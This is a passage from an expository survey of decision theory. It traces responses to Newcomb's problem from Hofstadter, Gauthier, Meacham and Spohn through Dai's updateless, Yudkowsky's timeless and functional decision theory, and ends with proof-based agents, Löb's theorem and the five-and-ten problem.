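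Meacham points out that a follower of EDT who could bind herself to betting on the Yankees before hearing the predictor would do so, and would avoid this loss. A follower of CDT cannot avoid her loss this way if the prediction was made before she was born.

### Superrational players and constrained maximisers

Douglas Hofstadter had argued for cooperation without any binding. In his 1983 *Scientific American* column, he described a prisoner's dilemma that he had put to twenty acquaintances. Each chose once, and Hofstadter scored that choice against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected.

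Hofstadter argued that if the problem has a correct answer, people who reason equally well, and know this about one another, will all find it. So they need only compare the outcome in which everyone cooperates with the outcome in which everyone defects. A player who reasons this way is "superrational" and cooperates. But fourteen of the twenty players defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

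In superrationality, each player chooses an answer to a problem that all the players share, and assesses that answer at the moment of choosing. No player's reasoning affects another's, so a causal evaluation would hold the other nineteen choices fixed whatever the player chose. On that evaluation, any one of Hofstadter's six cooperators would have earned $39 by defecting instead. Superrationality is therefore not CDT applied to a different set of options. Hofstadter's argument applies only among people who accept it, and most of his acquaintances apparently did not.

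David Gauthier's theory, set out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), relies on causes. A "straightforward maximiser" always performs the act with the best results for her. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier asked which disposition it is better to have. On Mintoff's summary of the argument, cooperating is rational when other people are sufficiently disposed to cooperate and know enough about everyone's dispositions.

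Suppose that the payoffs are those of the twin case, that a potential partner cooperates if and only if she judges the agent to be a constrained maximiser, and that she judges correctly 99% of the time. Constrained maximisation then has an expected value of $990,000 and straightforward maximisation one of $11,000, as with the implant. The two people need not think alike, so long as each can detect the other's disposition. The agent is choosing between dispositions, and she assesses them while they can still affect how others treat her.

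A causal decision theorist can agree up to this point. But Gauthier also held that an act which expresses a rational disposition is itself rational, and this does not follow from any claim about effects. Parfit (2001) objected with the case of a man whose disposition to ignore threats once saved his life. Someone now threatens to kill him unless he gives up a coconut. Parfit allowed that keeping a promise out of trustworthiness has some appeal after one has gained from being trusted. But he saw no reason to keep ignoring threats when it would get one killed, merely because ignoring them helped in the past. In a further version, a rescue party has just landed, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Parfit argued that Gauthier must then agree that it would be rational for the man to try to lose his disposition. Gauthier's test therefore favors acquiring the disposition at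 one time and losing it at another, and he needs a reason to prefer the earlier verdict.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher tried to repair Gauthier's version. His theory handles the problem of timing by assessing dispositions from a "critical point" early enough for them to affect the prediction. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, one could move the critical point back before her birth and attribute the disposition to the physical system that later produced her. But she does not yet exist at that point to choose the disposition, so it is hard to call it one of her options.

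Fisher accepted that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argued instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. A causal decision theorist could grant that praising people for profitable dispositions is useful, and still think that someone facing two boxes should take both.

It is also unclear whether one-boxing is the profitable disposition. Schwarz imagines a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the boxes look the same but a demon has filled the opaque one based on what she detected the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She has left it empty if the agent would one-box there and put in the million if the agent would two-box. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If they do, people who one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and people who two-box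 in it get $1,001,000.

Suppose an agent will face exactly one of the two problems, and the demon and the predictor are always right. Let x be the probability that she faces Newcomb's problem. Her prospects are:

- disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem: x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000
- disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem: x × $1,000 + (1 − x) × $1,001,000

The first disposition is better only if x is greater than about 0.50025. Schwarz sees no general reason to expect one problem more often than the other, and considers them equally fair. A reader of his essay replied that in everyday life people often trust those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on the agent's surroundings.

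### Meacham's plans

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne discussed binding because an agent who cannot bind herself can do badly even when nobody is predicting her. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so she accepts every piece and ends up at −9. If she could have bound herself at the start to taking only the first hundred, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed the outcome on Eve's inability to bind herself and not on her decision theory.

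Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding". An agent might have extra acts available, each of which takes her directly to the outcome of following some plan, or she might have the willpower to carry out any plan she makes. He argues that only extra acts could help here. An agent with perfect willpower who follows CDT at every step will make plans that agree with CDT at every step, so she will end up where she would have anyway. If she carried out some other plan, she would no longer be following CDT.

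He then rejects the defence that the three authors offer. Giving Eve extra acts puts her in a different decision problem, and the fact that a theory gives good advice there does not excuse bad advice in the original problem. Other rules, moreover, avoid the disaster without extra acts. Meacham constructs one, "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. Its formula is:

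CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

CS is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, values and available acts that an agent might have. The term ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in a world w on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and iu(w) is the value she initially set on that world. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. Her options are thus plans for a whole life, and she assesses them by the beliefs she began with, though she may do the calculation only now. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett later gave plans a similar role in a "policy-based" causal theory.

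The formula has an evidential version, which conditions on the strategy, and a causal version, which uses imaging. The causal version's recommendation again depends on which worlds count as close. If the closest world in which the agent follows a one-boxing strategy differs from the actual world only by a small miracle on Friday, the prediction is the same in both worlds and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. One-boxing comes out ahead only if she supposes that she already had the strategy when the predictor examined her. If the prediction was made before she existed, even that supposition leaves it unchanged, and the causal version recommends two boxes. The evidential version still recommends one, unless her initial beliefs already settle what the boxes contain.

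One objection to the rule is that it guides the agent by credences she has since revised. Meacham replies that she does not ignore what she has learned, since the strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief. He adds that the objection begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever maximises expected utility by her current beliefs. He thinks the rule should be judged by its verdicts, and he admits that some of them are strange. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the evidential version requires the agent to take only one, even though she can see what is in each. The rule also requires an alcoholic to go to a bar that she would enjoy, because the best plan is to go and not drink, although she expects that she would give in.

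In a footnote, Meacham extends the theory from one agent at different times to many agents. A "global" strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. Each agent follows the strategy assigned to her by the global strategy with the highest expected value, calculated from the credences appropriate to someone with no evidence. Like Hofstadter's superrational players, these agents evaluate what everyone does together, but they need not be similar to one another, since the global strategy can assign them different strategies.

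### Spohn's decision node

Spohn (2012), *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal decision theorist should one-box even without an implant or a new rule of choice. Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. His argument depends on separating an agent's decision from the act it causes, which he introduces with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm, and they get the money whether or not they drink it. By noon they will have nothing to gain from drinking, so it is hard to see how they could intend to do it.

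Spohn treats the decision as an event with effects of its own. If the man makes up his mind before midnight, the causes run as follows:

- decision → drinking → illness
- decision → scanner reading → reward

The man evaluates the decision by all its effects. Deciding to drink leads to a few hours of illness and $10,000, which is better than neither. So he decides to drink, and the next day he empties the glass without thinking about it again.

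The graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape. Spohn puts the agent's decision where the first section's graph had her disposition, and treats it as what she chooses. If she intervenes on the decision instead of the act, the arrows from the decision to the act and to the prediction both remain. Her probability for a full box then depends on what she decides, and the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The decision causes the prediction, though the act does not, and no effect comes before its cause.

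Spohn then reconciles this with the usual models, which include acts but not decisions. When he deletes the decision from the graph, its two effects, the act and the prediction, remain correlated, so the graph needs an arrow between them. An arrow from the prediction to the act would disappear as soon as the agent treated the act as her own free choice, because intervening on an act cuts every arrow into it. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, against the direction of time. He calls it a "shadow arrow" and interprets it as a trace of the hidden common cause. Applying CDT's formula to this smaller graph also favours one-boxing.

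Eells had included the decision in the graph too when he defended two-boxing, but he added an unknown common cause of both the decision and the prediction. In that graph the decision has no effect on the prediction, and Spohn agrees that the agent should then take both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. In the usual lesion case he advises the agent to smoke, but if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire and would not smoke.

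Spohn's verdicts on Newcomb's problem and the lesion are thus the ones a third theory must give, according to the first section. His graph fits the twin prisoner's dilemma less well. Twins who decide at the same time in separate rooms do not cause each other's decisions. Their similarity comes from a common origin that influences both decisions, as in Eells's graph, and a causal evaluation then favours defecting. Spohn developed a separate notion for such games, "dependency equilibria", under which cooperation can be rational.

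### Reconsidering at the boxes

In the usual story, the agent first hears about Newcomb's problem when she is standing in front of the boxes, so her decision seems to come too late to influence the prediction. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks they can have unexamined commitments too. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is the only one.

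Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. He makes this freedom part of the definition of Newcomb's problem. He also requires that participants have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction, and CDT and EDT would then no longer clearly conflict.

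Spohn answers the point about reconsidering with his definition of a decision, on which someone who has decided intends to keep to the decision and refuses to reopen it. If she foresees making a second decision about the same act, she has not made the first. This is a plausible account of what it is to have decided, but someone who has decided may still change her mind, as Spohn allows. His example is a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and, two weeks later, just as firmly refuses. If the agent does reopen the question at the boxes, the decision she is now making does not cause the prediction, so under CDT she should take both boxes. Most people who would reopen it will find the opaque box empty, since Spohn assumes that the predictor can tell real from apparent commitment.

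The appeal to a hidden commitment raises another difficulty. If the agent discovers on Friday that she has been a one-boxer since Monday, then on Friday she is not choosing whether to be one. Spohn's graph shows which commitment it was better to have, but at the boxes she wants to know whether to act on the commitment she has. In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger reaches one-boxing without an early decision, by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph. His approach is therefore closer to broad CDT than to the narrow theory Spohn wanted to keep.

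A useful test for all these proposals is to suppose that on Friday the agent is able to take either one box or both, and to ask what would lead her to take one:

| Proposal | What the agent evaluates | When | Why she takes one box on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant or self-rewriting | An operation on herself | Before the prediction | She can no longer do otherwise |
| Superrationality | The answer for all similar reasoners | At the moment of choice | The same argument applies on Friday |
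| Constrained maximisation | A disposition | While it can affect others | An act that expresses a rational disposition is rational |
| Disposition-based theory | A disposition | From an earlier critical point | Its acts count as rational |
| Cohesive theory | A strategy for every situation | By her initial beliefs | A rule says to follow the best strategy |
| Spohn's theory | A decision | Before the prediction | She refuses to reconsider |

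The implant and the rewriting are CDT applied to other options. They share its verdicts as well as its form, because the agent acts as CDT recommends whenever she has a choice. The same is true of Spohn's theory so long as an early decision leads to the act without any further choice. If she can reconsider, his theory needs an additional rule against doing so. The theories of Gauthier, Fisher and Meacham need an additional rule from the start. CDT cannot supply it, because even if CDT recommends adopting such a rule on Monday, it recommends breaking it for $1,000 on Friday. An agent who still follows the rule when she is free to break it is not following narrow CDT, even if she chose the rule only for its effects.

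An engineer could avoid the additional rule by changing what the agent wants. *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests this when it considers what decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that she does well over her lifetime. In Schwarz's version of the twin case, two prisoners who both confess serve five years each, and two who both stay silent serve one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose the prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, and so wants to minimise their total. If the twin stays silent, the total is two years if the prisoner also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so CDT permits it without appealing to similarity. Schwarz grants that such an agent would still take both boxes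 in Newcomb's problem, but thinks she would rarely face it in a world like ours.

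## 2006 to 2015: Treating a decision as the output of a computation

An agent's disposition cannot influence a prediction made before she had it, or a twin deciding in another room. Between 2006 and 2010, Wei Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Gary Drescher each proposed that an agent should choose as if she controlled something more abstract than her disposition. For Dai and Yudkowsky, this was the result of a computation. The same computation can run in both twins, or first in a predictor's model and later in the agent, and it has the same result wherever it runs.

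### Two calculators

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected them transistor by transistor and trust them to work, but you have not done the multiplication. Someone reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two are equally likely.

Both calculators are doing the same multiplication, so they must show the same answer. On an ordinary causal graph, however, they have only a common cause, such as the factory that built them. Once you know the initial state of each machine, learning about the factory adds no information, so the two displays are independent on the graph. The probability that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and you should be willing to pay up to $25 for a bet that wins $100 if this happens,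 even though the bet cannot win.

Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication:

- result of 678 × 987 → display in Mongolia
- result of 678 × 987 → display on Neptune

The node represents your uncertainty about mathematics, which behaves like uncertainty about a cause, though he does not claim that a number physically moves the displays. You can predict one display from the other, but once you know the product, neither display gives you further information about the other.

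Decisions can work in the same way. Suppose that Andy is a mind running on a computer. At 7 a.m. an experimenter copies him, then simulates what the copy will do when a recording announces that box B is already full or empty. She fills the box if the simulated Andy takes only that box. Andy himself hears the recording and chooses at 8 a.m. Someone who has inspected Andy's state at 7 a.m. may still not know what he will choose, but will expect the simulation to choose the same. The graph is then:

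- result of Andy's decision computation → simulated choice → box B → payout
- result of Andy's decision computation → Andy's choice → payout

This limits the tickle defence, in which Eells argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the box from her choice. Andy may know his starting state perfectly, but he does not know what it leads to until he finishes deliberating, so he still learns from his choice what the simulation did. This reply assumes that he cannot see every consequence of what he knows. Yudkowsky points out that a reasoner who could would never be uncertain about a computation.

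Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Spohn with discovering the same idea independently. But Spohn treats the decision as a mental event that causes the prediction. The result of a computation is not an event, so it can link twins who have no influence on each other, which Spohn's graph could not do.

### Drescher's raised hand

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) tries to show that people can make genuine choices in a deterministic universe. He describes choice as a mechanical process of working out what would be true if one took each action, then acting on one's preference among the results. He compares this to a motor, which exerts force even if the laws of physics determined long ago that it would turn (quoted in Tom Clark's 2006 review).

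In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher explained which sense of "would" he had in mind. His example assumes a deterministic universe, in which the laws of physics lead from certain states to his right hand being up exactly a billion years later. If he would like the universe to have been in one of those states a billion years ago, he need only raise his hand now. He does not change or cause the past, but he has as much choice about whether the universe was in one of those states as about whether his hand goes up.

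When Drescher supposes a different act, he holds the laws of nature fixed and lets the past differ as they require. Lewis instead held the past fixed and allowed a small miracle, a violation of the laws. Drescher concludes that an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, even if both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. If she took both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the large box empty. The million she sees is there, but she does not hold that fact fixed when she considers taking both.

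Drescher also recommends cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, for much the same reason as Hofstadter. A player who knows that the other will find the correct answer can predict that answer by solving the problem herself, just as she could predict a competent person's answer to an addition problem. Drescher knew of no satisfactory treatment of players with more limited rationality.

Like other backtracking readings of "if", Drescher's does not by itself distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. He needs a narrower relation, like Leslie's quasi-causation, that links an agent to her simulation but not a smoker to her arteries. He said he had no precise theory of this relation. He called the theory in his book "modified evidentialist" and hoped that Yudkowsky and others were developing something more rigorous.

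### Dai's program without updating

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) starts from a decision algorithm S that has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai considers what would change if S returned Y on input X rather than another output. Any program that runs S on X would continue from Y. The choice would also affect a program that runs a different algorithm whose output always matches S's.

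To connect this with the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that contains S. Since S may not know which program that is, it has a list of candidates. For each possible output, it forms probabilities about how all of them would run, and it returns the output with the highest value of:

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

Each E is a complete history of one program, and P_Y is the probability of those histories if the output is Y. The probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". The subroutine is a placeholder, because nobody knew how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts in general.

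The algorithm varies its output on the input it has received and holds the list of programs and their initial weights fixed. It never explicitly updates those weights on its observations. Dai shows the effect with "counterfactual mugging", a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*. In Dai's version, an agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks her for the $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and he asks her to pay. If he never errs, the two outputs have these values:

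- pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- refuse on heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

An agent who updates on the result of the coin flip compares having nothing with having $100 and refuses to pay, while one who follows Dai's rule pays even though she knows she will get nothing in return.

The rule still reproduces ordinary learning where learning is useful. In Dai's example, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm outputs a probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored on its accuracy. If the first ball was red, the algorithm's next output matters only in the worlds where the first ball was red. In those worlds the next ball is red 4/9 of the time, so 4/9 is the best output, as it would be after updating. The rule and updating lead to different outputs only when the agent's output on one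 input makes a difference in worlds where she never receives that input.

Choosing the output for one input at a time causes another difficulty. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if one says "left" and the other says "right". The best answer to 1 depends on what the algorithm answers to 2, and the reverse is also true. Dai later had the algorithm choose a whole policy, such as "left on 1, right on 2". In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, it maximises:

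EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy and M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the best policy before it uses any input, then looks up the act that policy assigns to its input. This became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

The formula has the same form as Meacham's rule for strategies, but Meacham's agent supposes that she follows a strategy, while an agent who uses UDT supposes that a function has certain values wherever anything computes it. On the causal version of Meacham's theory, a prediction made before the agent's birth stays the same whichever strategy she supposes she follows. Under UDT, the prediction varies with the policy if the predictor computed the same function.

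### Yudkowsky's intervention on the result

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps the causal graph and moves the intervention. A causal decision theorist sets the physical act, while an agent who follows TDT sets the node for the result of her decision computation. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, his summary from 2009, gives a formula that one can write as:

EU(a) = Σ P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of the universe) × U(o)

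This is Gibbard and Harper's formula with "this computation yields a" in place of "the agent does a", and with Pearl's graph surgery used to evaluate the conditional. By the standards of the first section, TDT therefore has the same form as CDT. But its verdict differs from narrow CDT's, and Andy takes one box, because setting the computation's result changes the simulated Andy's choice as well as his own.

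Before she intervenes, the agent conditions on what she knows of her own initial state. This step handles cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

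In Yudkowsky's model, the gene affects which decision computation a person runs but not what the result of that computation is. Similarly, pressing different buttons gives a calculator a different multiplication to do, but does not change any product. When an agent sets the result of her computation, her probability q that she has the gene therefore stays the same:

- chew: 0.89q + 0.08(1 − q)
- refrain: 0.99q + 0.11(1 − q)

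Chewing reduces her risk of death by between 3 and 10 percentage points, whatever q is, so she chews. TDT therefore gives the combination of verdicts required of a third theory in the first section. But these verdicts depend on the graph, and Yudkowsky conceded that he had no complete method for drawing such a graph when computations depend on each other, correlate only loosely, or reason about each other without simulating each other.

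The agent holds her observations fixed unless they are downstream of her decision. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that if she already knows a consequence of her output, she recomputes that consequence for each alternative output. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the million she can see is downstream of her output, so she takes one box. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is not downstream, so she holds heads fixed and keeps her $100.

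| | What the agent varies | What she holds fixed | How she uses observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher | Her act | The laws of nature | She lets them differ if another act would have required it |
| Dai, 2009 | Her output on the present input | The possible world-programs and their initial weights | As the input, without updating |
| Dai, later version | Her whole policy | The same | To look up her act once she has chosen the policy |
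| Yudkowsky | The result of her decision computation | Her initial state and whatever is not downstream of the result | She conditions on them but recomputes those downstream |

A deterministic computation has only one result, so all but one of the worlds that an agent considers under TDT are logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that CDT has a worse version of the problem. A causal decision theorist who imagines Andy taking one box while the simulation takes two can see at once that this is impossible, because identical computations would have given different results. An agent who follows TDT imagines worlds that she does not yet know to be impossible. Mathematicians did the same when they explored what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, before anyone had proved the theorem.

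The charge against CDT is not conclusive. Yudkowsky imagines a causal decision theorist replying that some outside force might press the one-box button for Andy. In that world Andy's computation still gives its usual result but his body doesn't carry it out, which is not a contradiction. Lewis's small miracle can have the same effect. The defence of TDT also works only while the agent does not know her result, so it leaves open what happens if she can prove what she will do.

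### Proofs instead of graphs

Soares and Fallenstein present a form of UDT that dispenses with the graph. The agent is a program A() that returns an act, or more generally a policy. The world is a program E() that returns an outcome and contains the agent somewhere inside it. The agent has the source code of both, and programmers have standard techniques for letting a program refer to its own code. It also has Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs. It then proceeds as follows:

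1. Take the best outcome o not yet considered.
2. For each available act a, check whether there is a proof of "if A() = a, then E() = o".
3. Return the first act for which there is a proof. If there is none, go back to step 1.
4. If no outcome yields a proof for any act, return the first act on the list.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, E() runs A() once for the agent and once for the twin, then looks up the agent's payoff. The best outcome is $1,001,000, which requires the agent to defect and the twin to cooperate. Both runs return the same act, so neither act can lead to this outcome, and the search finds no proof that one does. The next-best outcome is $1,000,000. If A() returns "cooperate", both runs return "cooperate" and the agent gets this payoff. The search finds this proof, so the agent cooperates.

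The agent connects its act to its twin's by proof, so nobody had to draw an arrow between them. This would also work if the twin's program were written in another language, given a proof that the two programs always agree. One can also regard this agent as using Gibbard and Harper's formula with a new reading of "if". The formula would recommend the same act if "if the agent did A, O would follow" were read as "there is a proof that if A() = A, then E() = O".

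*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) extends cooperation to programs that are not copies. Suppose two differently written programs each cooperate if and only if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them. Their axioms can establish that if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. So there is a proof that both cooperate, and they do. These programs follow a fixed rule and do not compare the value of their own acts, but their cooperation shows that proofs can link the choices of agents that have much less in common than copies do.

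### The five-and-ten problem

The same theorem can lead a proof-based agent to make an absurd choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Suppose its program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

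In the agent's logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent can prove that it will take the $5, it can therefore also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, or that it gets a million dollars. Löb's theorem shows how even a sensible agent can prove that it will take the $5. Let S be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

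1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then the program, if it searches for long enough, finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true, and the program can prove this by examining its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The program finds the proof and takes the $5. It has not made a logical error, since S is true. But a conditional about an act that the agent will not perform can be true without correctly describing what the act would achieve.

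### Repairs and their costs

The algorithm of Soares and Fallenstein avoids this mistake because it starts from the best outcome. They report a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014) that explains why this works. The algorithm begins with $10, and the rules of the problem directly imply that taking the $10 yields $10. It could go wrong only if it first found a proof that taking the $5 would yield $10, which would require a proof that it does not take the $5. But if it found such a proof, it would take the $5, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists.

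This protection requires the algorithm to establish that no proof of any length exists before it gives up on an outcome, and no ordinary program can do this in general. Soares and Fallenstein therefore assume a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can. They find this assumption acceptable in a definition of the best choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) later examined cooperation between agents with limited computing power.

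The second drawback is that the protection covers only an algorithm evaluating itself. Suppose the algorithm must find the best policy for a simple program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High" would pay 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. It can prove that the program never returns "Medium", so it can also prove that if the program returned "Medium", the payoff would be 3. It may then identify "Medium" as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to suppose that such a simple program returns something else, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

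*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another repair, for a related puzzle about whether to cross a bridge. The agent commits to defying any such proof. In the five-and-ten problem, this could mean taking any act that it proves it will not take. Suppose again that S is provable. The rules imply that taking the $10 yields $10, while S implies that it yields nothing, so it is provable that the agent does not take the $10. Under its commitment, the agent then takes the $10, which makes S false. Step 4 of the argument fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. A consistent agent never has to carry out the commitment, but it can never prove in advance that it will refrain from an available act, even a disastrous one. If its axioms were inconsistent, the commitment could make it perform that act.

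One alternative, presented in *Achilles Heels*, is to stop deriving counterfactuals from provable conditionals. The agent could then prove "if I take $10, I get nothing" and still believe that it would get $10 if it took it. This blocks the bad argument, but it also means the agent can't use the provable conditional in the twin dilemma to work out what its choice would achieve. The agent then needs some other source of counterfactuals, and according to *Embedded Agency*, calling them the agent's subjective inventions does not remove the mystery.

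Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty either. An agent that is certain to take the $5 gives the other act probability zero, and conditional probabilities given an event of probability zero are normally undefined. Making the agent occasionally act at random keeps the probability above zero, but the resulting conditional probabilities may be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein describe a machine that will take its best act only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. Conditional on taking that act, the machine is damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the act may look worse than it is. *Embedded Agency* likewise finds that neither probabilities nor forced exploration makes the agent choose reliably.

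### What logical counterfactuals would have to do

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that UDT needed a theory of "logical counterfactuals", meaning a theory of what else would be true if an algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give. To use a graph, one must first find the algorithm in a world made of molecules, even if someone has written it in another language or disguised it. CDT has a milder version of the same problem, because a sufficiently detailed physical description of an agent contains transistors or neurons but no single node for her act.

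Finding exact copies would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects, the expected values are:

- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

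The calculation is easy because the description of the opponent includes the agent's algorithm. A satisfactory theory would also have to cover opponents who have only an imperfect model of the agent and, more generally, how supposing that the agent's algorithm has a particular output affects every other algorithm.

In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an agent that uses UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. It does, and its best reply is 1. The agent's greater predictive power leaves it with $1 while the human gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein found this result uncomfortable. The human bases her choice on a general belief about UDT, not on a simulation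 of it, so it is unclear whether her number should stay fixed when the agent supposes that it writes something else.

When the theory uses proofs, it lacks an account of how to reason from a contradiction. If a deterministic algorithm returned a different output from its actual one, some law of logic or arithmetic would have to fail. The theory must specify which law fails and what follows for other algorithms, without letting every statement follow. Soares and Fallenstein thought a better understanding of uncertainty about logic might help, but they were not sure that these questions are meaningful or that any satisfactory way of reasoning about logical counterfactuals exists.

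## 2017 to 2020: The equation of functional decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of what else would be true if an algorithm gave a different output, but they did not find one. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which works around the lack of such a theory by requiring the agent to already have a graph of everything that depends on her decision function's output. Given the graph, FDT is a single equation that closely resembles CDT's, and anyone can calculate what it recommends.

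### Subjunctive dependence

Two calculators that are both adding 6288 and 1048 will agree unless one makes an error, as in Yudkowsky's earlier example. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

They think the agent in Newcomb's problem and the predictor's model of her are related in this way. The model might be a computer simulation, a set of notes or a picture in the predictor's mind. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but does not eliminate it, which is how they account for a predictor who is right only 99% of the time.

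Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agreement between two calculators on Earth need not come from a common cause in their shared history. Humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could discover arithmetic independently, they say, and their calculators would still agree. They also distinguish subjunctive dependence from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

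They then claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris watches her calculator and writes down the result. The display causes her to write what she does, and if it had shown something else, she would have written something else. An agent who follows FDT therefore considers the ordinary effects of her act as well as whatever else depends on her decision function.

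The scribe does not quite fit the definition, however, because she copies a number without adding anything, so she and the calculator are not computing the same function. She still counts as a case of dependence because she would have written something different if the output had been different. FDT needs this broader test to cover payouts and boxes as well as calculators. But the test is itself a counterfactual, and when the output belongs to a mathematical function, its "if" part could not be true.

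Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way to avoid such counterpossibles. The agent could leave her actual decision function alone and ask what would happen if she used a different one, since it is at least possible for her to have had another function. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled her actual function. For the prediction to change, she must imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function does so as if it behaved like the other one. She then needs to know how the world would look if her actual function behaved differently, which is the question she was trying to avoid.

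### The two equations

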